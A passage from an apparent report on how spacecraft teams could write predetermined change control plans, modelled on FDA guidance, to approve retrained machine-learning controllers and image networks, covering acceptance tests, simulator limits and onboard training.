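A spacecraft project could write its own predetermined change control plan and ask the satellite's operator to approve it before launch. For LeLaR, it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights in the same network layout, after operators alter a speed, torque or rotation limit |
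| Training | The existing simulator, with the new limits and any new wheel behaviour found in telemetry |
| Acceptance | No failures in 2,995 varied simulated turns, and no old test turn more than 10 seconds slower |
| Release | A file check, then one supervised pass with the conventional controller ready |
| Outside the plan | A new network layout, a new sensor or a new task such as docking |

The 2,995 turns would put the simulated failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Running them between experiments is practical, since at 100 seconds each they would take about 25 minutes in a simulator running 200 times faster than real time, or three and a half days with the flight processor in the loop.

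This plan would have covered the tighter limits after launch, which were the main reason for LeLaR's retraining. But the team also changed the scoring rule and widened the range of starting rotation rates, so the plan would have to permit those changes too, or the team would need separate approval for them. If the plan permits almost any change, however, the operator is no longer approving a specific one.

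The simulator is a bigger problem because a satellite team has to test a controller mostly in simulation, whereas a medical company can test a new version on recorded data from real patients. LeLaR's simulator left out the wheel delay, so a new version could have passed every planned test without ever running with that delay. The plan should therefore stop applying when telemetry contradicts an assumption behind the acceptance tests, until engineers have corrected the simulator and repeated the affected tests.

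Image networks with regular updates are a better match. Mission Control already planned four fixed checks for each new model on Persistence, and these checks make up much of a modification protocol.

Training on the satellite itself is harder to approve in advance, but possible. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ from place to place, if the manufacturer specifies how it will control and test them. For a satellite like SpIRIT, that would mean testing each new model automatically and having a way to restore the old one.

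An advance plan would have been less helpful for Remote Agent's deadlock, because nobody had foreseen the fault. The plan could still have set the minimum testing for an emergency patch, so the team would have known before its night of work whether the managers could accept the result. For an experiment that lasts a few weeks and expects a single update, writing and approving a plan may take longer than testing the update.
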